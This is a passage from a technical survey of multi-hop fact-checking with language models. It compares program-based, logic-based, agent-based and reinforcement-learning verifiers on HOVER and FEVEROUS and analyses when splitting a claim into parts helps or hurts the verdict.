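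Google can often resolve such a description, so this works better with web search than with a retriever that only matches words. It is less reliable when one description contains another, as in the version of the Carpentier claim where a race identifies a season and the season identifies a driver.

First-order logic itself does not have this limitation. The second half of the Cameron claim could be written as:

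∃x (Directed(x, *Interstellar*) ∧ Born(x, Canada))

This means that some x directed *Interstellar* and was born in Canada. The shared x links the two conditions, as the stored answer does in ProgramFC. FOLK's simplified notation has no such variables, so it is easier for a model to write, but the model has to keep track of which parts of the claim refer to the same person.

### Comparisons, negation and "some"

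The notations also handle comparisons differently. Both prompts include the claim that Thomas Friedman has won more Pulitzer Prizes than Colson Whitehead. ProgramFC's program gets each writer's number of prizes and then checks that Friedman's is larger. FOLK's predicates are Won(Thomas Loren Friedman, Pulitzer Prize) and Won(Colson Whitehead, Pulitzer Prize). Both would be true even if Whitehead had won more prizes, so the model has to take the comparison from the original claim.

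ProgramFC can express the negation "not both" as NOT (fact_1 AND fact_2), although Codex failed to do so for the *Bitter Jester* claim. FOLK uses a plain conjunction, which cannot negate two predicates together, so it would have to put the whole condition inside a single predicate.

ProgramFC has difficulty with claims about "some" person or thing. For HOVER's claim about Christian Bale and a 2010 movie with an American director, a Question step to identify the movie normally returns one title. If that movie's director is English, the program returns false without checking Bale's other films. The ∃x in the logical formula covers every film, but a program has to find and check each one. Pan and colleagues found that ProgramFC also struggles when a claim does not state the steps needed to check it, such as the claim that Aristotle could not have used a laptop.

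Neither method handles insufficient evidence well. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) point out in *Recon, Answer, Verify* that ProgramFC can return only two verdicts because its programs end in true or false. It would need changes to handle the full set of FEVEROUS labels.

### What a correct check guarantees

A program looks more rigorous than a paragraph of reasoning, which can mislead readers. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) warn that a logical guarantee applies to the formula, not to the sentence a person wrote. If a model mistranslates the sentence, the system can produce what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They found no study that measured this problem for fact-checking. The audit of ProgramFC comes close, since it found programs that ran without errors but checked the wrong thing.

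Splitting a claim can also lose the connection between two facts. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth". Both facts are true, but Mars's smaller mass does not cause its slower rotation. A checker that verifies only the two facts would accept the sentence. On 50 samples from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, three existing systems missed such connections in 48% to 78% of cases. Xie and colleagues did not test ProgramFC or FOLK. A program could include a separate Verify step for the causal link, but the model would have to recognize that the claim needs one.

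Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a claim can follow logically from true premises and still mislead, because people infer more from it than it entails. Translating claims into logic more accurately would not fix this. Programs are best suited to claims whose truth depends on a few separate facts, such as those HOVER's annotators wrote.

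### Debating the program before running it

Faulty programs cause most failures on 4-hop claims, so an obvious improvement is to correct the program before running it. Xue, Liu and colleagues do this in *Program-Guided Refinement with Debate*, using several instances of a language model. One writes a program with the same three functions as ProgramFC. Two others, called debaters, look for mistakes. One debater has a list of common error types with examples, while the other looks for any kind of flaw. They read each other's comments and revise their own until both accept the program or they reach a round limit. Another instance then uses their comments to rewrite the program.

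With Qwen2.5-32B as the backbone model and gold evidence, the results were mixed:

| Method | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 68.47 | 65.75 | 63.91 | 88.01 |
| With debate | 71.49 | 63.60 | 63.43 | 89.50 |

Debate helped on 2-hop claims and on FEVEROUS-S, where most claims are simpler, but not on 3-hop and 4-hop claims. This is disappointing because program errors are most common on 4-hop claims. Either the debaters missed the structural mistakes or the rewriting introduced new ones.

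Xue and colleagues report that with the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, debate halved the error rate on HOVER, from 6.8% to 3.3%, but raised it slightly on FEVEROUS-S, from 11.0% to 12.0%. This rate is the share of claims for which the system returned an error instead of a verdict, so it does not show whether the remaining programs matched their claims. An automatic measure of whether programs are faithful to their claims gave conflicting results for this model. Debate raised the score for individual steps from 18.2% to 48.7% but lowered the score for whole programs from 19.1% to 6.6%.

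The debate system took 22 hours to generate programs for HOVER, compared with 40 for ProgramFC, but it wrote only one program per claim, while ProgramFC wrote several for its vote. With the 32-billion-parameter model, removing debate cut the time from 24 hours to nine, but the results became less stable.

ProgramFC scores lower with Qwen2.5-32B than it did with Codex and FLAN-T5 in Pan and colleagues' tests, even though Qwen is newer. In Seo and colleagues' test, the same Qwen model scored about 78 with a plain prompt. The claims and prompts differed, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about whether a capable model still benefits from a program.

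### Reusing programs and asking one question at a time

Researchers have also applied the two notations to related tasks. Hao and Wu, in *Fact Verification on Knowledge Graph via Programmatic Graph Reasoning*, apply programs to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, and limit each program to a set of predefined functions. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) uses predicates like FOLK's to split claims in a four-agent system. *CECOR* (2026) writes Question, Verify and Predict steps for correct claims, then uses these steps to insert controlled errors. This produces training data for models that correct false claims.

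Shukla and colleagues replace the fixed program with questions chosen one at a time. In their system, RAV, one instance of a model asks a question, another answers it from the evidence, and the first decides what to ask next. Each question either requests a piece of information or checks a single relation. After at most ten questions, a third instance gives a verdict, chosen from two, three or five labels. For a claim that the author of *The Shame of the Cities* died before the author of *L'Opoponax*, RAV first identifies the authors as Lincoln Steffens and Monique Wittig, then asks when each died. Later questions can use earlier answers, as in ProgramFC, but the model does not need to plan them all in advance.

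With gold evidence and Llama 3.1 70B, RAV scored 76.82, 71.88 and 67.94 on HOVER claims with two, three and four hops. These scores are one to three points above ProgramFC's original results, but the two systems used different models. On FEVEROUS, RAV scored 90.63, two points below ProgramFC. The same Llama model with a plain prompt scored 64.82, 63.56 and 57.27 on HOVER, so RAV's questions added between 8 and 12 points. The plain prompt may have been weak, since a similar Llama model scored much higher in Seo and colleagues' test.

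## The case for agents that plan, search and revise

ProgramFC writes a whole program before it looks anything up. If the search for a film's director returns the wrong person, the remaining lines still run as written. Supporters of agents see this as the main weakness of a fixed plan. In an agent, a language model chooses each step using the result of the last one. The agent can therefore search for something the original claim did not suggest, reword a failed search, or correct an earlier step.

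### Three questions about one claim

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *BiDeV*, trace their system on a HOVER claim with the label "supported". The claim is that Charles Russell directed a superhero fantasy film in 1994 and that a certain TV host acted in it, namely the host of the show that VJ Logan won. It names neither the film, the show nor the host. The system fills in one of them per round:

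| Round | Question | Answer | Change to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which film is it? | *The Mask* | The title is added |
| 2 | Which show did VJ Logan win? | *America's Most Smartest Model* | The title is added |
| 3 | Who hosted that show? | Ben Stein | His name goes before "the host" |

The claim now names every person and thing it refers to. The system splits it into four statements, such as that Ben Stein had a part in *The Mask*, finds all four true and labels the claim supported.

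ProgramFC and FOLK both misjudged this claim. ProgramFC's program looked up who directed the film and then put the answer where the film's title belonged, so it checked whether Charles Russell had directed "the film Charles Russell". It also treated VJ Logan as the name of a show. But a correct program would need only three Question steps and one Verify step, so the claim requires careful reading more than a plan that changes. Agents should help most when a search fails or returns something unexpected.

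### An early loop that decides when to stop

BiDeV runs up to three rounds. An earlier system, which Pan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *QACHECK*, built on InstructGPT, has the model decide after each round whether it knows enough:

1. The model judges whether the facts collected so far settle the claim.
2. If they don't, it writes the next question.
3. The system answers the question and gives a supporting passage.
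4. The model judges whether the answer adds anything useful. If it doesn't, the system discards it and asks another question.
5. Once the model has enough facts, or after five rounds, it gives a verdict and an explanation.

For the claim that sunlight reaches the deepest part of the Black Sea, the system would generate the questions "How deep is the Black Sea?" and "How far does light travel through water?"

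QACheck's macro-F1 was 55.67, 54.67 and 52.35 on HOVER claims with two, three and four hops, and 59.47 on FEVEROUS-S. Its HOVER scores average 54.2, the same as InstructGPT's with a single chain-of-thought prompt. This was a poor test of the loop because QACheck can search Wikipedia, but by default InstructGPT "recites" the evidence from memory. The paper also compares the results with closed-book scores.

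### Clarifying the claim and filtering the evidence

In BiDeV, GPT-3.5 identifies things the claim mentions but doesn't name, rewrites the claim and splits it into statements. A FLAN-T5 model with three billion parameters uses the evidence to answer questions and check the final statements. The system also looks for missing attributes. For example, to check whether one novelist is younger than another, it finds that the second was born in 1914 and then checks whether the first was born after that year. Before each answer or check, GPT-3.5 removes paragraphs irrelevant to that step.

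Liu and colleagues also reran ProgramFC on GPT-3.5. With gold evidence, BiDeV scored 3.0, 3.2 and 5.6 points higher than ProgramFC on claims with two, three and four hops. With paragraphs from BM25, its lead on 4-hop claims was only 2.2 points, so clearer questions did not solve evidence retrieval for long claims.

Removing BiDeV's step for identifying unnamed people and things lowered its scores most. Results also improved with additional rounds before levelling off, which supports asking one question at a time. The filter seems useful too, since BiDeV's scores kept rising as the number of retrieved paragraphs grew from two to ten, while ProgramFC's rose and then fell. But rewriting the claim was not enough by itself. When FLAN-T5 judged the rewritten claim as a whole, the 4-hop score with gold evidence fell from 70.6 to 63.4, below ProgramFC's 65.0.

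### Reviewing each step before the next

Rewriting a claim can also hide an error in it. *ReflectFact* gives the example of a claim about a film described as a 2017 American black comedy. An agent identifies the film as *War Dogs* and replaces the description with the title. *War Dogs* came out in 2016, so the replacement removes the false year from the claim that every later step uses.

ReflectFact works much like BiDeV but reviews its reasoning steps. The same model receives a step's input and output, with a reminder that the step is part of a fact-check and an instruction to report any error. If it finds an inconsistency, it repeats the step using that criticism. The method assumes that models are better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them.

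These macro-F1 scores all come from GPT-4o-mini with gold evidence:

| Method | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 76.72 | 73.10 | 68.89 |
| BiDeV | 80.08 | 74.57 | 69.95 |
| ReflectFact without the step review | 80.68 | 73.77 | 69.98 |
| ReflectFact | 83.33 | 76.91 | 73.74 |

This comparison is the best evidence that revising helps, because every row uses the same backbone model. Without the review, the agent beats a plain prompt by about a point on 3-hop and 4-hop claims. The review adds another 3.1 points on 3-hop claims and 3.8 on 4-hop claims, so most of the gain on these longer claims comes from revising, not from the plan.

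However, the plain prompt was a fairly weak baseline. Seo and colleagues added solved examples to their prompts, which raised HOVER scores by nearly as much, on average, as ReflectFact's overall lead of 4.4 points. ReflectFact also always receives the gold evidence, so it never has to search.

The review does not stop all errors from spreading. In a sample of 40 mistakes, 33 arose when the model was writing and answering sub-questions, and the model had invented facts in about 24 of these. A model that reviews its own work may also miss what it missed the first time.

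### Changing the plan when a step fails

ReflectFact can repeat a step, but the order of its stages stays the same. *Trification* describes a system that can add new steps to its plan. The plan is a graph with four types of step:

- **SEARCH** looks for evidence.
- **REFINE** replaces a vague phrase with what earlier steps have found. In a claim that "these actions" led to a fine, it inserts the names of the court cases.
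- **THINK** draws an intermediate conclusion from several results.
- **JUDGE** gives the verdict.

Each step starts as soon as the steps it depends on have finished, so independent searches can run at the same time. If a THINK or JUDGE step lacks evidence, the model writes a new branch of the graph to look for it, up to three times per claim.

In the open-book setting, with BM25 retrieving ten paragraphs per search, Trification scored 75.13, 66.42 and 66.23 on HOVER and 74.72 on FEVEROUS-S. Removing the REFINE steps lowered these scores by 3.4 to 5.2 points. Removing the THINK steps as well lowered the HOVER scores by roughly another six points. Replacing vague phrases therefore helped, as it did in BiDeV.

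But these scores come from a version that never changed its plan. The researchers tested the revising version only on claims that the fixed version had judged wrongly, 150 from each test set. They report that macro-F1 rose from 0 to 28, 42 and 50 on HOVER claims with two, three and four hops, and to 60 on FEVEROUS. The scores started at zero only because of how the claims were chosen. With two possible labels, random guessing would correct about half of them, so the HOVER results are no evidence that revising the plan helps. The revising version also searched the web instead of Wikipedia, and the researchers did not measure how many correct verdicts it would have made wrong.

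*Trification* reports that earlier agents with changing plans did worse than agents with fixed ones. This result depends on whether PACAR, a 2024 system with the highest average among the earlier methods, is classified as a fixed planner. *Trification* classifies it that way, but *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) describes PACAR's planning as dynamic.

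### Opposing teams of different models

Lo and colleagues argue that agents running on the same model tend to reinforce one another's mistakes. Their system, CARP, uses different models and assigns them to opposing teams. It first splits the claim into parts and builds a graph linking every mention of the same person or thing. A planner then decides which parts to check first.

CARP also searches in steps. It adds the passages found so far to the next query, so an article on *Interstellar* would bring Nolan's name into the search for his birthplace. At each step, for up to four steps, it keeps the three chains of passages with the smallest total distance between each query and the passage it returned. A smaller distance means a closer match in meaning.

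One team then looks for evidence that supports the claim and the other for evidence against it. Each reads the other's arguments and may change its position, but must explain any change. A separate moderator reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CARP scored 74.89, 66.52 and 65.36 on HOVER and 73.15 on FEVEROUS-S in the open-book setting. In the ablations, which used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, other parts of the system appeared to matter more than the debate. Removing the claim graph lowered scores by 2.7 to 5.2 points, while removing the debate lowered them by 1.5 to 3.2. On 4-hop claims, reverting to a single search lowered the score by 4.5 points, compared with 2.7 for removing the debate.

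In the open-book setting, using two models instead of one made even less difference. GPT-4o and Claude together scored only 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than GPT-4o alone. In the closed-book setting, the pair scored about three to four points lower than GPT-4o, because the moderator tended to reject a claim when the models disagreed and had no evidence to settle it. Lo and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of a point may be noise.

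### Dozens of calls for one verdict

CARP also requires a lot of computation. With two models, it makes about 34 calls for a 2-hop claim and 58 for a 4-hop claim. With GPT-4o and Claude, a 4-hop claim uses about 255,000 tokens and takes over two minutes. On 3-hop claims, adding Claude to GPT-4o increases the number of calls from 29 to 46, for a gain of less than a point.

Agents can make fewer calls by reusing evidence. *MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that alternates between writing a thought, searching and reading the result, for at most five steps. It stores what it finds under the names of the people and things involved and consults this memory before it checks the next claim. On a sample of 100 HOVER claims, the memory reduced searches from 348 to 216, and macro-F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.63. The saving might be larger on the full development set, where about three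 claims were derived from each original question, but that would reflect how HOVER was built.

Another way is to search again only when the model is unsure. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tests an agent of this kind on two other datasets, where about a quarter to a third of the claims needed a second search. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on ClimateCheck, which contains claims about climate. The samples were small, so these changes amount to a gain of six claims and a loss of two. The second search also returned eight passages instead of three, so part of the gain may come from the extra passages.

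### Gains from the method or from the model

Most of these agents run on different models, so their scores are weak evidence of which design is best. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

| System | Models | Evidence | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDeV | GPT-3.5, FLAN-T5 | Gold | 77.59 | 69.91 | 70.63 | 92.39 |
| CARP | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gold | 78.32 | 74.68 | 73.28 | 94.50 |
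| ReflectFact | GPT-4o-mini | Gold | 83.33 | 76.91 | 73.74 | not tested |
| BiDeV | GPT-3.5, FLAN-T5 | Open-book | 73.44 | 63.62 | 60.41 | 69.01 |
| CARP | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Open-book | 74.89 | 66.52 | 65.36 | 73.15 |
| Trification | not named | Open-book | 75.13 | 66.42 | 66.23 | 74.72 |
| MERMAID | GPT-5-mini | Open-book | 72 | 59 | 62 | not tested |

*Trification* identifies its backbone only as "a high performance model", while the earlier agents in its comparison ran on older models such as GPT-3.5. Its lead of about two points could therefore come entirely from the difference in models. MERMAID has a similar problem. With GPT-5-mini, it beats the best earlier HOVER results in its table by only one to four points, and those results come from FOLK and ProgramFC on GPT-3.5.

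A stronger model makes little difference within CARP. In the open-book setting, CARP scored only 0.4 to 2.9 points higher on HOVER with GPT-4o alone than with Llama 3.1 8B alone. Lo and colleagues take a similarly small gap between their model pairs as a sign that a good framework can make up for a weaker model. It could also mean that the framework limits a strong model. With gold evidence, CARP on GPT-4o scored between 72.9 and 78.5 on HOVER, while a single GPT-4o prompt in Seo and colleagues' test scored 78.2 without examples and 85.4 with nine. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of claims, but it gives no sign that CARP's roughly 30 calls produce better results than a single call.

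The underlying language model also has to be able to plan, search and revise repeatedly. Cao and colleagues found that Llama models often repeated the same searches until the prompt filled up, and then misjudged claims for which they had already found the right evidence. OpenAI's open models relied on memory instead of searching.

### Rewarding a model for good searches

All the agents above get their behavior from prompts. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to search and judge by rewarding good attempts. *Veri-R1* applies this to two small models with three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. During training, the model writes a plan, searches a text collection up to three times, and gives a label with a list of evidence. The reward for an attempt is:

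R = w × R_label + R_evidence + R_format

R_label is 2 for the right label and 0 otherwise. R_evidence is the number of gold items the model cites, divided by the number of distinct items in its list and the gold list combined. R_format is 1 if the output follows the required format. The weight w discourages guessing. For a supported or refuted claim, it is 1 if the model cites all the gold evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise.

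The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same claim. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move at once. As *DeLIVeR* (2026) explains, the older method PPO needs a separate estimate of how much reward to expect, which GRPO replaces with the group's average. Suppose a claim has three gold sentences and the model makes four attempts, all in the right format:

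| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, exactly the three gold sentences | 4.0 | 1.51 |
| Right label, two gold sentences and an irrelevant one | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| Right label, no gold sentences | 1.0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong label, no gold sentences | 1.0 | −0.90 |

The correct guess without evidence gets no more reward than the wrong answer. If all four attempts had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the claim.

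### Results on claims outside the training data

*Veri-R1* trains on FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, another set of multi-hop claims from Wikipedia, and keeps HOVER for testing. Joint accuracy here requires both the right label and the right evidence, although the evidence rule is looser for "not enough information". All figures are percentages.

| Model | FEVEROUS, joint | FEVEROUS, label | HOVER, joint | HOVER, label |
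|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 16.9 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 28.9 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 13.3 | 41.4 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after training | 19.3 | 53.2 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o, not trained further | 26.6 | 65.0 | 59.3 | 73.6 |

The gains on HOVER show that some of what the models learned carries over to another dataset. Qwen mostly improved at citing the right evidence, since its labels improved by only 1.4 points, while Llama improved at both citing evidence and labeling claims. However, HOVER is fairly similar to the training data, because EX-FEVER also requires combining linked Wikipedia articles, and the test included only 2-hop HOVER claims.

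The models needed to practice with a real search tool. When the researchers used the same reward but gave the models the evidence during training, joint accuracy on HOVER fell slightly for Qwen and rose by only four points for Llama. Training the models to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning also did little. Both evidence-related parts of the reward mattered too. Without R_evidence, Qwen's citations improved for about 40 training steps and then got worse. Without the weight w, Qwen began to take shortcuts after about 60 steps, and the share of its answers that cited all the gold evidence dropped sharply.

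The data were cleaner than usual because the researchers kept only claims for which GPT-4o had chosen exactly the right label and evidence. This filter removed mislabelled claims, but probably many difficult ones too.

*From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by rewarding each stage of the check, so a model can learn from a good question even when its final verdict is wrong. *DeLIVeR* trains only the part that writes questions, using GRPO to compare several sets of questions for the same claim.

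### Training a model to write shorter chains

*Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses the same algorithm to improve how Qwen3-8B reasons over evidence. The model writes its reasoning as a graph that starts from facts in the evidence, and each conclusion must follow from facts or conclusions already in the graph. For the Cameron claim, the facts that Nolan directed *Interstellar* and was born in London would lead to the conclusion that the film's director was not born in Canada. The paper borrows its notation from causal models, but the links in the graph only show which statements depend on which.

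Merely asking Qwen3-8B for such a graph lowered its accuracy on 3-hop HOVER claims from 57.6% to 47.2%. On EX-FEVER, accuracy first rose and then fell as the chains grew longer. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. They first trained it to imitate graphs from a larger Qwen model, then used GRPO with rewards for reaching a correct verdict, using more facts than intermediate conclusions, and keeping the length within a set range.

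Accuracy on HOVER rose from 56.3% to 73.4% on two-hop claims, from 57.6% to 63.2% on three-hop claims and from 48.3% to 60.9% on four-hop claims. Most of the gain came from imitation, the first stage of training. In the ablation, accuracy was 73.3% after that stage and 75.4% after the second stage, GRPO. The second stage depended on the length reward, without which accuracy dropped to 64.3%.

Unlike *Veri-R1*, this method was trained on HOVER, so its results don't show that the skill carries over to other claims. Even with that advantage, its three scores average only about 65% when weighted by the number of claims. The BERT verifier that Jiang and colleagues trained on HOVER in 2020 reached 73.7% overall with retrieved evidence. The two may have used different evidence, but the newer method's main advantage over the old verifier seems to be a readable chain of reasoning.

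## Does splitting a claim into parts improve the verdict?

ProgramFC, FOLK and most of the agents split a claim before judging it, while a trained verifier or a direct prompt judges it whole. Splitting makes each check simpler and can give the retriever a new name to search for. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' results, in which running a program raised FLAN-T5's score on 4-hop claims by 7.6 points. But the parts may leave out something the whole sentence expressed, such as a cause, and every extra check adds a chance of error.

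### The arithmetic of four checks

Suppose a claim has four parts, a verifier judges each part correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. If the system accepts the claim only when the verifier approves all four parts, it accepts a true claim with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If exactly one part is false, the system accepts the claim only when the verifier misjudges that part and approves the other three, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7%.

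| Accuracy on each part | True claims accepted | Claims with one false part rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 90% | 65% |
| 90% | 66% | 93% | 79% |
| 95% | 81% | 96% | 89% |
| 99% | 96% | 99% | 98% |

Splitting a claim into parts biases the verdict towards "not supported" unless the checks on those parts are very accurate. In a test where half the claims are true, a system whose checks are 90% accurate would reject about 64% of all claims.

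Splitting a claim improves the verdict only if the accuracy in the last column is higher than the verifier's accuracy on whole claims. A weak model that gets 58% of four-part claims right when judging them whole would gain a lot from checking each part with 90% accuracy. But a model that judges whole claims as accurately as o1 did on HOVER, at 85% to 88%, would need 93% to 95% accuracy on each part just to do equally well by splitting them.

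Real errors are rarely independent. If two parts depend on the same article and the model misreads it, both checks tend to fail together. More true claims therefore pass than the table suggests, which weakens the tilt toward rejecting claims but doesn't remove it.

### Four kinds of splitting error

The arithmetic also assumes that the parts add up to the claim. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases where a system gave the right verdict on the whole text and the wrong one after splitting it. They found four kinds of error:

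- The parts leave something out. One claim was that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The parts mention the visas and the deportations but not the reason.
- A part becomes ambiguous. A sentence on Robert Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium turned into several statements about "the bacterium", which could be any bacterium.
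- The splitting goes too far. A sentence that North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean became three statements, each of which suggests that a single continent surrounds it.
- The meaning changes. For the claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, the model wrote four statements that they did not. All four are true, so a perfect verifier would accept a false claim.

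The kind of splitting error depends on the prompt. The FActScore prompt, which aims for one fact per part, tends to split claims too finely. The VeriScore prompt, which extracts only statements that can be checked against evidence, more often leaves out part of the claim.

Verdicts improve when a model reviews and repairs the parts before they are checked. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions, this step raised the balanced accuracy of FActScore's splits from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 for unsplit answers. The reviewing model could also return a text whole if it judged that no splitting was needed, so part of the gain may come from splitting less.

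### Strong and weak verifiers

Hu and colleagues directly compared whole texts with split ones, running a separate search for each part. The table gives balanced accuracy on FELM and on WiCE, a set of claims taken from Wikipedia.

| Texts | Verifier | Whole | Split by VeriScore | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck 7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
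| FELM | MiniCheck 7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

They conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and hurts strong ones. The WiCE results mostly fit this conclusion, since AlignScore gained a little from finer splitting while MiniCheck, a much stronger verifier, lost up to nine points. The pattern is less clear on FELM, where GPT-4o-mini, the stronger verifier, gained two points with VeriScore, though that is only about four of the 184 verdicts in the test.

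Hu and colleagues also report a large gain in F1 for MiniCheck on FELM, from 48.1 to about 68. This gain overstates the benefit, because about 54% of the answers are supported, so a system that labeled every answer "supported" would have an F1 of 70.

*MiniCheck* reports similarly mixed results from an earlier test, which split claims into two to four facts each and required the document to support all of them. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3 to 75.6, while the cost of the test rose from $107 to $212. Across the datasets, splitting multiplied time and cost by two to four. Among the specialised verifiers, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3. SummaC-CV, one of the weakest verifiers in the comparison, lost the most, which doesn't fit the idea that weak verifiers benefit. The best MiniCheck model lost 1.4 points, perhaps because it had already been trained to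 check several facts at once.

Each claim in that test needed only one document, which the system already had. The result may not hold for a claim that draws on four articles, and *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence.

### How the system combines the parts

Hu and colleagues gave each part a score between 0 and 1 and accepted the text if the harmonic mean of the scores was above 0.5, rather than requiring every part to pass. With four parts, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a mean of 0.30, so the system rejects the text. With 30 parts, one score of 0.1 and 29 of 0.9 give a mean of 0.71, so the system accepts a text that contains a false statement. If the low score is 0.01, the mean falls to 0.23 and the system rejects the text.

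This sensitivity may explain some odd results on BingChat, a set of chatbot answers averaging 352 tokens, which FActScore split into about 58 parts each. GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% of the supported answers when it judged them whole, but only 17% after splitting. MiniCheck's rate rose from 23% to 87%, but after splitting it also accepted most of the unsupported answers. Both verifiers then had a balanced accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing.

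### Longer texts gain more

Splitting a claim should help more when the claim contains more to check. Hu and colleagues tested this by building claims from one to nine sentences of the same BingChat answer and having GPT-4o split each claim into a fixed number of parts. The figures are F1 scores.

| Number of sentences | Whole | Three parts | Nine parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
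| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence made the verdict worse, but splitting five sentences into three parts raised F1 by 11 points. At every length, the best-scoring number of parts never exceeded the number of sentences. This is good evidence that splitting long texts into a moderate number of parts helps.

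Results on claims made by joining sentences are weaker evidence about multi-hop claims, which are hard more because of the links between facts than the number of facts. A 4-hop HOVER claim averages only about 32 tokens. The joined sentences can also stand alone, whereas the parts of a multi-hop claim often depend on one another.

The paper explains its results with a simple model. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity k, with k₀ for the whole text and k_d for an average part. Let e_r be the chance that a single search misleads the verifier, E_r the same risk added up over the searches for all the parts, and E_d the chance of a splitting error. Then:

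Accuracy on the whole text = A(k₀) × (1 − e_r)

Accuracy after splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r)

Splitting a claim improves the verdict when the verifier's gain in accuracy from judging parts outweighs the added errors. Suppose a verifier is 80% accurate on whole claims and 92% accurate on parts, and a single search for the whole claim misleads it 5% of the time. If the split introduces an error 10% of the time and the searches for the parts mislead the verifier 12% of the time, splitting lowers overall accuracy from 76% to 73%. A weaker verifier that is only 60% accurate on whole claims would improve from 57% to 73% if it did equally well on the parts.

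Hu and colleagues did not measure these error rates, so the model offers an explanation but cannot predict when to split a claim. It also leaves out the problem shown in the first table, because it includes A(k_d) only once, no matter how many parts have to pass.

### Separate evidence for each part

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests disagree partly because they paired the parts with evidence differently. They took 399 complex rumours from PHEMEPlus, a collection of Twitter posts about breaking news with related articles, and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part as true, false or unverified and marked the passages that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours that were known to be true or false.

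| Input to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and its articles | 56.4 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the articles repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own passages | 62.7 |
| Parts without labels, all the articles repeated for each | 58.1 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own passages | 54.9 |

The best split input scored 6.3 points higher than the whole claim, but it included the correct label for every part, which no real system has. Without the labels, the same passages led to a lower score than the unsplit claim, so matching each part with its own evidence was not enough by itself, although the paper credits it for the gain.

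A more realistic version used labels predicted by Qwen3-14B. With separate passages, the score was 59.6, about three points higher than for checking the whole claim, though scores varied by a similar amount between runs. With the articles repeated for each part, the score fell to 43.4. Mistakes about the parts evidently do more damage when it is harder to match the evidence to each part.

Even with correct labels for every part, the model reached only 62.7. At least for this model, the truth of these rumours evidently does not follow in any simple way from the labels of their parts.

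Akhter and colleagues also tested MMM-Fact, a benchmark covering many subjects, where splitting lowered macro-F1 from 75.5 to 68.8. The parts had no labels, and the prompt repeated all the claim's evidence after each part. Every claim had six to ten sources, so the prompt's length may have caused some of the loss. On COVID-Fact, where each claim has one source, the loss was 1.1 points and could be due to chance.

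The type of labelling mistake also affects the verdict. A smaller model that often answered "unverified" labelled the parts less accurately than Qwen, with a macro-F1 of 46 against 57. Yet when each part had its own passages, its labels led to nearly the same score on whole claims, 58.4 against 59.6. Wrongly labelling one part "false" can cause a true claim to be rejected, while "unverified", a label ProgramFC lacks, leaves the question open.

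### Judging the claim whole

Sun and colleagues propose a method, Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate, that avoids writing sub-claims. One of their examples is a HOVER claim about an actor and director who starred in *East/West* and appeared in a comedy with Anatoly Ravikovich. The actor is Oleg Menshikov, but a system that split the claim linked the description to an unrelated person called John Hanson, so every later check was about the wrong man.

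Their method has three steps:

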